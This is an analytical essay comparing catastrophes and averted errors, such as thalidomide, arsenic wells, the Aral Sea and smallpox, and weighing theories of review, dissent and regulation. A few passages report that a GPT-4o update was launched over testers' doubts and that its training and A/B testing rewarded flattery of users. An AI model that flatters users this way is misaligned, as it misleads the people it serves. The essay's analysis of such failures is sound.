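| Aral Sea | Yes, until 1991 | Partly; planners ignored warnings | Slow | Very hard to reverse; whole river basin | Over 60 years, unfinished | Over 90% of the water lost |
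| Siberian river diversion | Yes | Little | Forecasts only | Hard to reverse if built | Cancelled in advance | No water diverted |
| Bangladesh wells | No | Officials ignored warnings but punished nobody | Slow and distorted | Partly reversible; tens of millions of people | Over 40 years, unfinished | About 35 million people drinking water over the legal limit in the late 1990s |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | No | Partly; the maker played down nerve damage | Slow | Permanent injuries; 5 million users | 4 years | About 5,000 injured children |
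| Thalidomide, Britain | No | No sign of it | Slow | Permanent injuries; national sales | 3 to 4 years | Hundreds of injured children |
| Thalidomide, United States | Yes, over sales | No | Slow | Permanent injuries; up to 20,000 trial patients | Never on sale | At least 17 injured children |
| Thalidomide, East Germany | Yes | Common in the state; no sign of it here | Slow | No domestic sales | Never on sale | No known injuries from domestic sales |
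| Swine flu vaccination | Partly | Partly; the president never met the critics | Fast | Some lasting injuries; 40 million people | 11 weeks | About 380 cases of a nerve disorder, 20 deaths |
| GPT-4o update | Yes | Partly; managers overruled testers | Distorted before launch, fast after | Easy to reverse; 500 million weekly users | 5 days | Nobody has measured it |

A condition is necessary if no catastrophe happens without it, and sufficient if every error made under it becomes a catastrophe. An amplifier makes an error more harmful but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

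### Reading the columns

Catastrophe does not require centralized authority. In Bangladesh, families bought most of the wells themselves, and West Germans and Britons took thalidomide by choice. Centralized authority doesn't always lead to catastrophe either. The Soviet leadership cancelled the canal, and East Germany kept thalidomide out.

The effect of central authority depends on what the authority has the power to do. The Chinese state could compel every commune to plant and deliver grain as ordered, so its mistakes reached everyone. The East German ministry and the FDA had only the power to refuse a drug on everybody's behalf. If either had wrongly approved thalidomide, people in that country would have been no worse off than West Germans, who could still decide not to take it. The power to refuse can also do harm by keeping out a useful product, but it cannot force a bad one on anyone.

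Expert errors can also become catastrophes without suppressed dissent. Nobody punished the Calcutta dermatologist who found the first arsenic patients, yet the wells went untested for years. East Germany is evidence against the claim that only open societies stop errors. It routinely punished political critics and still escaped thalidomide, though perhaps only because of its default rule.

In the swine flu program and the GPT-4o launch, decision-makers went ahead without properly hearing people who had doubts. The harm stayed fairly small because hard evidence arrived soon afterward. Dissent seems to matter most when there is no other early warning. Kelsey's objection to thalidomide mattered so much because the first clear evidence about birth defects was more than a year away.

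Slow or distorted feedback comes closest to being a necessary condition. It was present in all five catastrophes, although this is partly true by definition, because people who can see harm at once usually stop the practice before it becomes a catastrophe. It is not sufficient. Thalidomide's effects took just as long to appear in the United States as in West Germany, but the United States avoided a catastrophe because far fewer people there were taking the drug.

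Scale has the same problem of definition, since a disaster that reached few people would not be on the list. But scale alone did not produce a catastrophe in 1976 or in April 2025. Irreversibility is less common than it seems, because although deaths and birth defects are permanent, the practices that caused them were often easy to stop. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in a day, and the Chinese government could have stopped exporting grain whenever it chose. The Aral Sea is the only case in which the main difficulty was stopping the practice.

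In all five catastrophes, a great many people were using the product or living under the policy before reliable news of the unexpected harm reached anyone who could stop it and was willing to believe it. The swine flu program and the GPT-4o update also reached a great many people, but the news came quickly. In the other three cases, the news would have been slow, but few people or none were exposed. This pattern fits all ten rows, but with so few rows, a determined reader could probably find other patterns that fit as well.

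### Disasters picked because they were disasters

The main flaw in most comparisons of this kind is that the cases were chosen for their outcomes. Suppose a country runs 1,000 programs, 800 under a central authority and 200 under local ones, and 1% of each kind end in disaster. A historian who studies the ten disasters will find eight under central authority and may conclude that central authority is dangerous, although both kinds fail at the same rate. To learn anything about causes, the historian would also have to study some of the 990 programs that did not fail.

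Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, warn that when studying company failures, hindsight can make chance look like a predictable failure, failed firms may differ from ordinary firms in other ways, and authors tend to pick cases that fit their own biases. They therefore treat their cases as parables and not as direct evidence of causes. As a partial remedy, they apply their framework to the ten largest American bankruptcies, a list they did not choose themselves.

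Adding averted errors to the table helps, but those are a selected group too. People remember Kelsey because thalidomide turned out to be terrible, but they forget the reviewers who held up harmless drugs for a year and the many central programs that worked without trouble. The entries also depend on how hard people have looked. Scholars have spent decades searching Chinese archives for silenced critics, while hardly anyone would look for silenced critics of a successful road-building program.

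The most useful evidence therefore comes from comparing cases that differ in little besides the condition in question. The four thalidomide rows involve the same drug and the same delay, so the amount of exposure is the obvious explanation for the difference in harm. He and Wu's comparison of Chinese counties, all under the same national government, is better evidence about suppressed dissent than anything in the table, although the effect was small.

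### Smallpox eradication

A fair comparison also needs a centrally run campaign that succeeded, and smallpox eradication is the best known. The WHO's governing assembly adopted the goal in 1959, and an intensified program under the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson began in 1967. It had the ambition and scale of many planning disasters. It also inherited the mistaken belief that vaccinating 80% of a population would stop the disease from spreading. In crowded parts of India, smallpox kept spreading after officials had reported reaching that figure.

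William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced a smallpox outbreak in December 1966 without enough vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with two-way radios which villages had cases, then vaccinated people there and in places where the disease was likely to spread next. The outbreak ended while much of the population was still unvaccinated. His method, later called surveillance and containment, then became the eradication program's main strategy. West and Central Africa had their last cases in 1970, and the last natural infection in the world was in Somalia in 1977.

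During a severe epidemic in 1974, the health minister of Bihar, India, wanted to abandon the new method and return to mass vaccination. Foege recalls in his memoir, *House on Fire* (2011), that a local doctor objected. When a house in his village caught fire, the doctor said, people poured water on that house and not on all the others. The minister allowed the method one more month, and it began to work.

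The teams fighting smallpox got unusually good feedback. The rash is easy to recognize and usually appears about two weeks after infection, so a team could learn within a month or so whether it had contained an outbreak. Henderson's staff also judged their progress by the number of cases rather than vaccinations. Judged by vaccinations, the Indian program would have looked successful all along, just as Bangladesh met its target for safe water by counting wells.

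The program was also less centralized than it looks. The WHO set one goal for the world, but it could not give orders to governments, and field teams were free to try other methods. This allowed Foege to try a different method and show that it worked, which a Chinese commune member who doubted close planting could not do.

By contrast, the WHO's malaria campaign, which began in 1955, relied heavily on spraying houses with insecticide according to a standard plan. Mosquitoes became resistant, money ran short, and in 1969 the WHO dropped worldwide eradication as a near-term goal. Malaria is biologically much harder to eradicate than smallpox, so the rigid plan can explain only part of the failure. The smallpox campaign also had faults. The historian Paul Greenough has documented vaccinators in South Asia using force against people who refused.

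### Do centralized societies have more variable results?

Large samples of countries avoid some of the problems of picking cases. The economist Raaj Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, made a general argument about what to expect from them. He imagined a society's wealth divided equally among investment managers who act independently. All of them make mistakes, some are more capable than others, and nobody can tell beforehand exactly who they are. With one manager, the society's fortune depends entirely on that person. With a hundred, good and bad results largely cancel out. The average return is the same, but the spread is much smaller:

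Spread of the total = spread for one manager ÷ √(number of managers)

Sah expected centralized societies to have more very good results and more very bad ones, and contrasted Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore with Idi Amin's Uganda. He did not claim that centralized and decentralized societies would do equally well on average, since central decisions can also bring economies of scale and better coordination, though coordination takes time and depends on fallible communication. If one bad ruler pushes a society below some threshold, for example by losing its credit abroad, the damage can last through many later rulers.

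An old reply to this argument is that a society with few rulers will choose them more carefully. Imperial China and Britain's colonial civil service both selected officials by examination. Sah thought the gain was limited because candidates learn to pass the test and nobody knows which abilities will be needed. A larger group is more likely to include someone with the right abilities.

Sah's argument depends on the managers being independent. If their results are correlated, adding more of them helps less. The standard formula gives these figures for 100 managers, each with a spread of 10:

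| Correlation between managers | Spread of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 |

Bangladeshi families roughly fit the last row. Millions made their own decisions, but nearly all believed that clear water from underground was safe. Dispersed authority protects people from one person's mistake, but it does little when everyone believes the same wrong thing.

Economists have mostly tested Sah's idea by comparing growth in autocracies and democracies. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth varied more under autocracy, between countries and within them, and that the best and worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. A blog article, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, reports their estimate that the variance was 4.5 times as large under autocracy as under democracy.

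Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used a much longer record, with data on 184 countries beginning in 1789. He calculated each country's average growth per person in each decade.

| Yearly growth over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Upper limit of the worst 10% of decades | −1.6% | +0.1% |
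| Upper limit of the worst 5% of decades | −2.7% | −0.5% |

The standard deviations imply a variance about 2.3 times as large under autocracy, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the sample. A country that shrinks by 2.7% a year loses about a quarter of its economy in a decade, and one in twenty autocratic decades was at least that bad. Knutsen also estimated that autocracy raised the chance of a shrinking economy five years later by about 5 percentage points; the overall rate was 34%. His result for year-to-year swings is weaker and loses statistical significance in one version that compares each country only with itself.

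The greater variance is well established, but we don't know what causes it. If good and bad rulers were responsible, growth should change when the ruler does and stay fairly steady in between. Easterly tested this in *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), using records of leaders in 150 countries from 1858 to 2004. Under autocracy, growth varied more within one ruler's time in office (a standard deviation of 6.3 points) than between rulers (5.7). Even the 5.7 overstates the differences rulers make, because an average over a few volatile years is partly luck. When Easterly simulated growth in autocracies whose rulers made no difference, the standard deviation between rulers was still 4.0.

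Rulers do seem to have some effect. Easterly acknowledges a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken in which growth shifted after autocrats died in office by accident or illness, but not after democratic leaders did. In one of his own smaller samples, rulers explained slightly more of the variance in growth under autocracy than under democracy. But he thinks the best explanation of the evidence is that democracies are better at absorbing outside shocks, such as a fall in commodity prices. He adds that autocracies tend to be poor, prone to war and dependent on commodities, and that autocracy often stops mattering once he controls for such differences.

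If Easterly is right, correction time explains the difference better than Sah's lottery does. A democracy would do better because it adjusts sooner when something goes wrong, whether or not it picks better leaders.

Sah's prediction of unusually good outcomes has also lost some support. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) combines six indicators, including health, education and the quality of decision-making, for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Some autocracies grew very fast, but few did especially well on the combined measure. A larger share of democracies than of autocracies exceeded any given score. Some of the indicators are close to being features of democracy, but most of the findings held when only three that are less so were used.

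Growth also varies among autocracies. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares average yearly growth from 1961 to 2010. It was 1.37% in autocracies where one person or a small elite holds power, 2.31% in those with working parties or other institutions, and 2.4% in democracies. It is less clear which institutions help. Knutsen found faster growth in autocracies with well-organized parties, but not in those whose legislatures constrained the ruler.

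None of these studies measures sincere expert error. They suggest that bad outcomes are worse where power is concentrated, which supports calling concentrated power an amplifier. The studies rely on growth figures that autocracies may exaggerate, as China did in 1958, so the worst decades may have been worse than recorded.

### Sen on famine, democracy and the press

Amartya Sen gave the best-known general account of why some governments let disasters continue. In an essay reprinted by the AFT, an American teachers' union, he observes that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. *Democracies and Famines* (2016) sets out his reasoning: newspapers report the hunger, opposition politicians attack the government, and voters can remove it. He mainly compares India, where famines stopped after independence, with China, which had, as ThePrint quotes him,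 "no opposition parties and no free press." According to a Los Angeles Times article (1998), Beijing pursued much the same policies for three years after they had failed.

Studies of other famines support a weaker version of the claim. *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, which covers developing countries from 1972 to 2000, finds that people can die of famine in democracies but that fewer probably will. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, describes a famine that happened despite a free press, pluralist institutions and a government that took food supplies seriously, and blames worsening relations with foreign donors. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, raises the case of Bihar in 1966–67, when India was a democracy.

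In a study presented by the World Peace Foundation, 13 of the famines and severe food emergencies in post-colonial Africa, or 59%, occurred under closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections. The foundation considers this strong support for Sen. But the figure supports him only if such regimes governed less than 59% of the time. The historian's ten disasters have the same problem.

Sen's account explains the Chinese famine well. It also fits the Siberian canal plan, which writers could attack in national journals even though there were no free elections. It explains thalidomide and arsenic much less well. West Germany had a free press throughout the four years thalidomide was on sale, but the press helped only after Lenz had found the cause. A free press can help convince a decision-maker much sooner, but journalists cannot report a harm that nobody has noticed.

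Sen recognized this limit. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was enough above China's to cause more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Those deaths from undernourishment and disease happened across the whole country every year, so they seldom became a scandal that could threaten a government.

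### Perrow on complexity

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems designed to be both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack to absorb a fault. Nuclear plants have both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely shuts down another.

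Two of the cases fit Perrow's theory fairly well. OpenAI believes that several changes to GPT-4o looked beneficial individually but did harm together, which is what Perrow meant by complexity. China's grain system was tightly coupled, because there were no private stores and quotas did not fall with the harvest. Restoring that slack would have saved many lives, even if the planners had kept believing in close planting.

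The other catastrophes had much simpler causes. Perrow's theory is about systems that break down, but thalidomide, the tube wells and the irrigation canals did harm while working as designed. Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts also dispute that accidents are unavoidable. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found organizations that had very few accidents because everyone was trained to look for small errors and report them.

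### Scott and his critics

James Scott traces the worst state-made disasters to simplification, high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society. His account fits China and the Aral Sea best. It also fits the Siberian canal well, where only the weak civil society was missing and the public's ability to resist made the difference. In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott writes that a utopian plan goes wrong when its supporters have no commitment to democracy or civil rights, and "brutally wrong" when the society cannot resist. His list of high modernists includes several men who worked in democracies, such as the New York planner Robert Moses and the American defense secretary Robert McNamara.

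Critics have objected that Scott attributes too much to the state. The anthropologist Fernando Coronil argued that markets also do great damage by imposing simple categories on people's lives. Another anthropologist, Tania Li, pointed out that donors, charities, missionaries and experts run many improvement schemes alongside governments or without them. The tube wells of Bangladesh support both criticisms, since they spread mostly through aid and private sales. Scott did not claim to explain every disaster, so these criticisms limit his theory more than they refute it.

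The economist Brad DeLong complained that Scott had largely repeated Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning without admitting it. Hayek argued that planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. That argument does not fit all of these cases, because local people did not always have the missing knowledge either. Villagers in Bangladesh could not taste the arsenic in their water, although Chinese farmers did know that crowded seedlings die.

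Scott's choice of cases is also open to the objection about selection. Smallpox eradication was a sweeping scientific plan that relied on standard forms and sometimes on force against people too weak to refuse, yet it succeeded. Scott accepted that public health depends on the kind of simplification he described, and he praised the CDC's disease records. His four elements are better read as a description of how some plans became disasters than as a test that would have identified those plans in advance.

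### How the conditions feed one another

Each of these accounts concentrates on one or two conditions, but the conditions also make one another worse. Blattman and colleagues cite the political economist Ronald Wintrobe on the "dictator's dilemma," in which people censor themselves because they fear the ruler, so the ruler loses information he needs to survive. Rulers may also prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones, which would leave fewer people able to recognize an error.

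Fear can quickly ruin a chain of reports. In an invented example, news of a bad harvest has to pass from a commune to the county, the prefecture, the province and the capital. If there is a 10% chance at each of the four steps that someone turns it into good news, the bad news reaches the capital 66% of the time. If fear raises that chance to 50%, it gets there only 6% of the time.

Good news also becomes almost uninformative. Suppose half of all harvests are bad and officials always report good harvests correctly. With the lower chance of distortion, a harvest reported as good still has a 26% chance of being bad. With the higher one, that chance is 48%, barely below the 50% the leader would have assumed without the report. Punishing critics therefore silences them and also makes reports from everyone who saw the punishment less reliable.

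Subordinates can withhold information without being afraid. Garicano and Rayo model a subordinate who hides compromising information to protect the boss from the consequences of knowing it, so even a boss who is willing to listen may not hear it.

Distorted feedback in turn makes dissent easier to dismiss, because a leader who trusts bad numbers can silence an accurate critic in good faith. Peng Dehuai's warning at Lushan contradicted thousands of reports of record harvests, so it could look like disloyalty or panic. OpenAI also had to weigh its testers' doubts against favorable figures.

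These effects grow stronger over time. At the Aral Sea, each further year of irrigation made the mistake harder to admit. Centralized authority can make them worse, because criticism of a country's only plan can easily seem like criticism of the person who chose it.

It is hard to say how much of the Chinese death toll was due to any one condition, because each made the others worse. Officials sent in false reports out of fear, those reports discredited the people who were not afraid to tell the truth, and quotas based on the false figures left people hungry. News got through more easily when it did not have to pass up the chain of officials, as with the bare trees after the sparrow campaign and perhaps the shortages in counties near a railway.

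## What the successful checks had in common, and what checks cost

Frances Kelsey had five advantages when she held up the approval of thalidomide: the power to stop the sale, a law that put the burden of proof on Merrell, no stake in the drug's success, a source of information besides Merrell, and superiors who backed her.

Few other objectors had all five, and some succeeded without having them all. The first five objections in the table worked, and the last four did not stop anything in time. Some entries are judgments.

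| Who objected | Could stop it | Burden of proof on those proceeding | Independent of the project | Own information | Backed from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelsey, thalidomide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| East German drug committee | Through the ministry | Yes | Mostly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Swine flu vaccine monitors | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Critics of the Siberian canal | No | No | Mostly | Yes | By some officials |
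| Zhang Jinfu, sparrows | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saha, arsenic | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Florence, thalidomide in Britain | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alexander, swine flu vaccine | No | No | Mostly | No | No |
| OpenAI's testers | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The successful objectors differed from the unsuccessful ones in that they could stop the project themselves or persuade somebody who could. This explanation is partly circular, because the only evidence that Mao was willing to listen to Zhang is that he did. Independence did not distinguish the two groups, and neither did having their own information, since three of the four unsuccessful objectors had it too.

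The FDA's own history is better evidence. Barbara Moulton had the same formal power as Kelsey, but it was much less useful because her superiors did not support her. Thalidomide also needed approval from Canada's regulators, who gave it quickly. A veto is of little use if the person who holds it doesn't look closely or expects to suffer for using it.

Independence matters because pay and promotion can distort people's judgment. Garicano and Rayo model a manager with wide discretion and strong short-term rewards, who picks projects that look safe but expose the organization to a small chance of ruin. They illustrate this with the insurer AIG in the financial crisis. Such a manager is a poor judge of whether to stop a project. The vaccine monitors are an exception, since they worked for the agency running the program. But they had started counting complications before anyone had a reason to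 hide them, and many of their reports came from doctors outside the agency.

A separate source of information helps for a similar reason. In another of Garicano and Rayo's models, a boss has to decide whether to interrupt a project, using information a subordinate has gathered. A subordinate who wants the project to continue gives the boss only a vague account. A reviewer who relies on the project's own reports has the same problem.

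### One approval or two?

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends largely on whether a project needs both approvals or only one. Sah and his fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz compared the two arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they call a hierarchy, a project must pass every level. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one of several decision-makers accepts it, so an inventor turned down by one investor can try another.

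Suppose that a reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and that the reviewers judge independently.

| Rule | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 96% | 51% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 90% | 22% |

The second row comes from multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 and 0.3 by 0.3. In the third row, a project fails only if both reviewers reject it, which happens to 4% of good projects (0.2 × 0.2) and 49% of bad ones (0.7 × 0.7). Neither two-reviewer rule is better in general, because each reduces one kind of error by allowing more of the other.

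Whether it is better to require one reviewer's approval or both depends on the stakes. Suppose half of all projects are good and each good one gains 10. If a bad project loses less than about 7.6, requiring one approval is better, and above that requiring both is better. If a bad project loses 100, requiring both still lets through enough bad projects to produce an average loss. Requiring four approvals then gives the best average result, but it rejects 59% of the good projects.

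The committee of three does better than a single reviewer on both counts, but it takes three people's time. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied this trade-off in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* and worked out how a committee's best size and level of consensus depend on the circumstances.

All these figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If their judgments of bad projects have a correlation of 0.5, then

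Chance that both pass a bad project = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

Two required approvals now pass 19.5% of bad projects instead of 9%, so the second reviewer stops only about half as many as before. With a correlation of 1, the figure is 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was probably closer to this extreme than to independence, because it rewarded the same flattery that training had rewarded.

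Reviewers may also all be good or all be bad because the same person chose them. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralized. An able person at the top appoints able people, while a poor judge can fill a whole organization with other poor judges. The CDC's vaccine committee ran the same risk in 1976 because the agency's director had nominated its members.

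### When it pays to wait

The reviewers in this model must accept or reject a project at once, but real reviewers can often ask for more evidence first. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100. If the planners wait, they lose 1 but can find out which it will be.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
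| Wait, then act only if the project is good | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
| Act now, but withdraw if it goes wrong, losing only 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |

Waiting is far better than acting when the loss is permanent, but acting at once is slightly better if the planners can withdraw in time. In that case, waiting would be better only if it reduced the payoff by less than 0.5. The project and the odds are the same in each row, so whether waiting is better depends on how reversible the error is.

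Waiting can also be right when a project looks worthwhile. If the possible loss were 80 instead of 100, acting now would be worth 1, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor going ahead, but waiting would still be worth 8.

Arrow and Fisher made this argument about developing natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. A government that dams a valley can't restore it after learning how much people valued it, but a government that preserves the valley can still build the dam if it learns that nobody cares. The argument holds even if nobody dislikes risk, because the gain comes entirely from being able to use what one learns.

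Economists call this gain quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, compares it with a related measure used by financial economists. Quasi-option value is the value of learning once the decision-maker has waited, while the financial measure is the net value of waiting. In the example with a loss of 80, quasi-option value is 8 (the difference between waiting with and without learning) and the financial measure is 7 (the difference between waiting and acting now).

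Kelsey's delay was informative because millions of people elsewhere were taking thalidomide. The United States learned about the drug partly through the harm it did to West German families. If every country had refused it in 1957 and nobody had run better tests, doctors would have learned nothing about it from four years of waiting.

Bangladesh could have learned with much less harm by testing each well before anyone drank from it. Even an imperfect test is valuable. If the planners in the first example could detect only half of the bad projects, waiting would be worth 3, still better than −1.

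Waiting can do irreversible harm too, because a patient who dies before a useful drug arrives gains nothing from its later approval.

### What strict drug rules cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this downside for the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs effective. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

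Peltzman built a model to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law, based on the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of new drugs already introduced. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962, then applied it to the years that followed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he blamed the law for the whole decline. He also compared the United States with Britain and found that Americans got 1.13 new drugs for every one the British got in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71.

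Having fewer new drugs would have mattered little if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman therefore looked for signs that the drugs approved after 1962 were better than the earlier ones. He used the lists of drugs that public assistance programs in Illinois and California would pay for, and the American Medical Association's published evaluations.

| Share of new drugs | Before the law | After the law |
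|---|---|---|
| On the Illinois list | 31% | 27% |
| On the California list | 43% | 29% |
| Possibly ineffective, or no better than a cheaper drug, on a harsh reading of the association's evaluations | 20% | 10% |

The state lists show no improvement. The association's evaluations show some, but chance could explain the difference. Peltzman found that even before the law, poor drugs lost about 13% of their market share each year as doctors learned about them. He estimated that only $17.3 million a year was wasted on each year's new drugs. He concluded that the law had worked much like an arbitrary quota, with a net effect on consumers equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all their drug spending.

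The political scientist David Seidman wrote that policymakers gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to such attempts to weigh the costs and benefits of drug regulation. In 1975 the journal that had published Peltzman's study ran a critical comment on it by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of Peltzman's estimate. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that drop to ordinary market forces, and his model predicts a recovery, but the model rests on only 15 years of data. The thalidomide scandal may also have made companies and doctors more cautious, whatever the law required. But it would have done so in Britain too, so the comparison with Britain is the stronger part of his case.

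The study also has little bearing on Kelsey's kind of check. Peltzman left out the law's effects on safety, and he noted that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the older law. His results are evidence against requiring proof of effectiveness and the extra testing that came with it, but not against a veto over unsafe drugs.

Later research suggests that the right level of strictness varies with the disease. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. A lower limit keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones, unless the trial is larger. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo weighed these two errors using figures on how much harm each disease does. They calculated that the best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assumed no existing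 therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was stricter than 2.5%.

A high limit does harm of its own if doctors treat every approved drug as proven. Suppose one in ten drugs that reach a trial works, and the trial passes 80% of those. With a 2.5% limit on passing drugs that don't work, an approved drug has a 78% chance of working. If half the drugs tested work, the chance rises to 97%. The trial evidence is equally strong in both cases, but a doctor should be much more confident in the second.

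Bayesian statistics accounts for this difference by combining a trial's results with earlier evidence. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the FDA issued guidance on Bayesian methods for medical devices in 2010 but had held back from doing so for drugs. The agency has now drafted guidance on using these methods to produce the main evidence that a drug is safe and effective. This could reduce the burden of proof where earlier studies are encouraging, but it also means companies and reviewers can argue about which earlier studies should count.

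The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known recent case of faster approval. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But a pandemic is an extreme case, because delay is unusually harmful and trials give results quickly when so many people are catching the disease. The finding therefore doesn't show that a sleeping pill should also get accelerated approval.

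### Protection first, then trial and error

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, despite many warnings and some close calls. They had expected to find poor regulation. After studying toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and global warming, they concluded that luck and delayed effects explained part of the absence of catastrophes, but that regulators had also acted more sensibly than most people thought.

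They consider trial and error the normal way to solve complicated problems. It works well if mistakes have bearable consequences and clear feedback arrives fairly soon. When either condition is missing, they recommend changing the problem until trial and error is safe enough to use. They found regulators using five strategies to do this.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Protect against the worst outcome | Containment buildings around early nuclear reactors |
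| Err on the side of caution | An American ban on most fluorocarbon aerosols before there was direct evidence of harm |
| Test in advance | Worst-case experiments with genetically altered bacteria |
| Learn from experience | Better training for reactor operators after Three Mile Island |
| Set priorities | Choosing a few chemicals each year, out of more than 60,000 in use, for further tests |

Genetic engineering came closest to using all five. In the mid-1970s scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required precautions for the rest, including the use of bacteria unlikely to survive outdoors. Researchers then tested the worst cases they could think of. The results were reassuring, and over the following years the agency dropped all the prohibitions and most of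 the precautions.

The researchers therefore faced a heavy burden of proof at first and a lighter one as evidence came in. A check that can be relaxed is much less burdensome than a permanent one. The Delaney Clause, an American rule against food additives found to cause cancer in animals, could not be relaxed in this way. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, they found something questionable in nearly all food, and officials rarely applied the rule.

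Reactors were harder to regulate. Once they grew so large that no building was certain to contain a meltdown, safety depended on preventing every serious fault, and there was always another precaution to consider. Deliberately melting down a reactor would not have settled the matter, because a meltdown can happen in many ways and one test would have shown only one.

When feedback is slow, people need to adjust differently, by trying several methods at once. Engineers on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb, did this because they did not have time to wait for one way of enriching uranium to fail before trying the next. The smallpox teams gained the same advantage from being free to try other methods.

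None of these strategies determines how much to spend on safety. In 1982, after about a year and a half of work, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed an explicit safety goal for reactors. One common suggestion was to accept as much risk from reactors as people accept from driving. But a reactor accident could kill many more people at once than a car accident, and its victims would not have the partial control that drivers have. Morone and Woodhouse think that better risk analysis cannot settle such questions, because people disagree about how much they are willing to pay for safety.

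Their claim that the United States had avoided catastrophe is also more doubtful than they suggest. They define a severe threat as one that could kill thousands of people a year, and they cite estimates that chemicals at work and in consumer products, together with air and water pollution, caused 4 to 10% of cancer deaths. More than 400,000 Americans a year were dying of cancer in the 1980s, so even 4% is more than 16,000 deaths a year. The total is easier to overlook because many separate hazards, including asbestos, contributed to it. The record is therefore weak evidence that the strategies worked, though they may still be good ones.

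### Wildavsky's case against prevention

In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that avoiding risk can itself be very dangerous. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought it was usually better to rely on resilience, by which he meant learning from errors and recovering from them.

Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political writers, summarizes two of his reasons. If a government bans a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades, they may switch to one they know much less about. And if it makes everyone follow the practice that currently looks safest, nobody can discover a safer one. Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, he denied in a letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), that it had refuted his claim that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

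The history of early pesticides supports him. Morone and Woodhouse describe how American beekeepers noticed in the 1870s that sprayed orchards were killing their bees. Entomologists tested this by netting a tree with bees inside and spraying it as usual. By the 1890s experts were advising farmers to wait until the blossom had finished to spray, and orchard owners, who needed the bees, quickly agreed. The history of DDT supports him less well, because persuasive evidence of its harm took about 25 years to accumulate.

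In Bangladesh, a rule that held back every tube well for years of study would have left many children drinking from ponds, but testing each well once for arsenic would have caused very little delay. Wildavsky's objection is therefore strong against long delays and sweeping bans, but much weaker against a cheap test.

Too many precautions can hide the important ones. Morone and Woodhouse cite a proposal that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should demand only the design changes essential to a reactor's performance. By the time of the proposal, the commission had so many requirements that its staff struggled to keep track of the ones that mattered.

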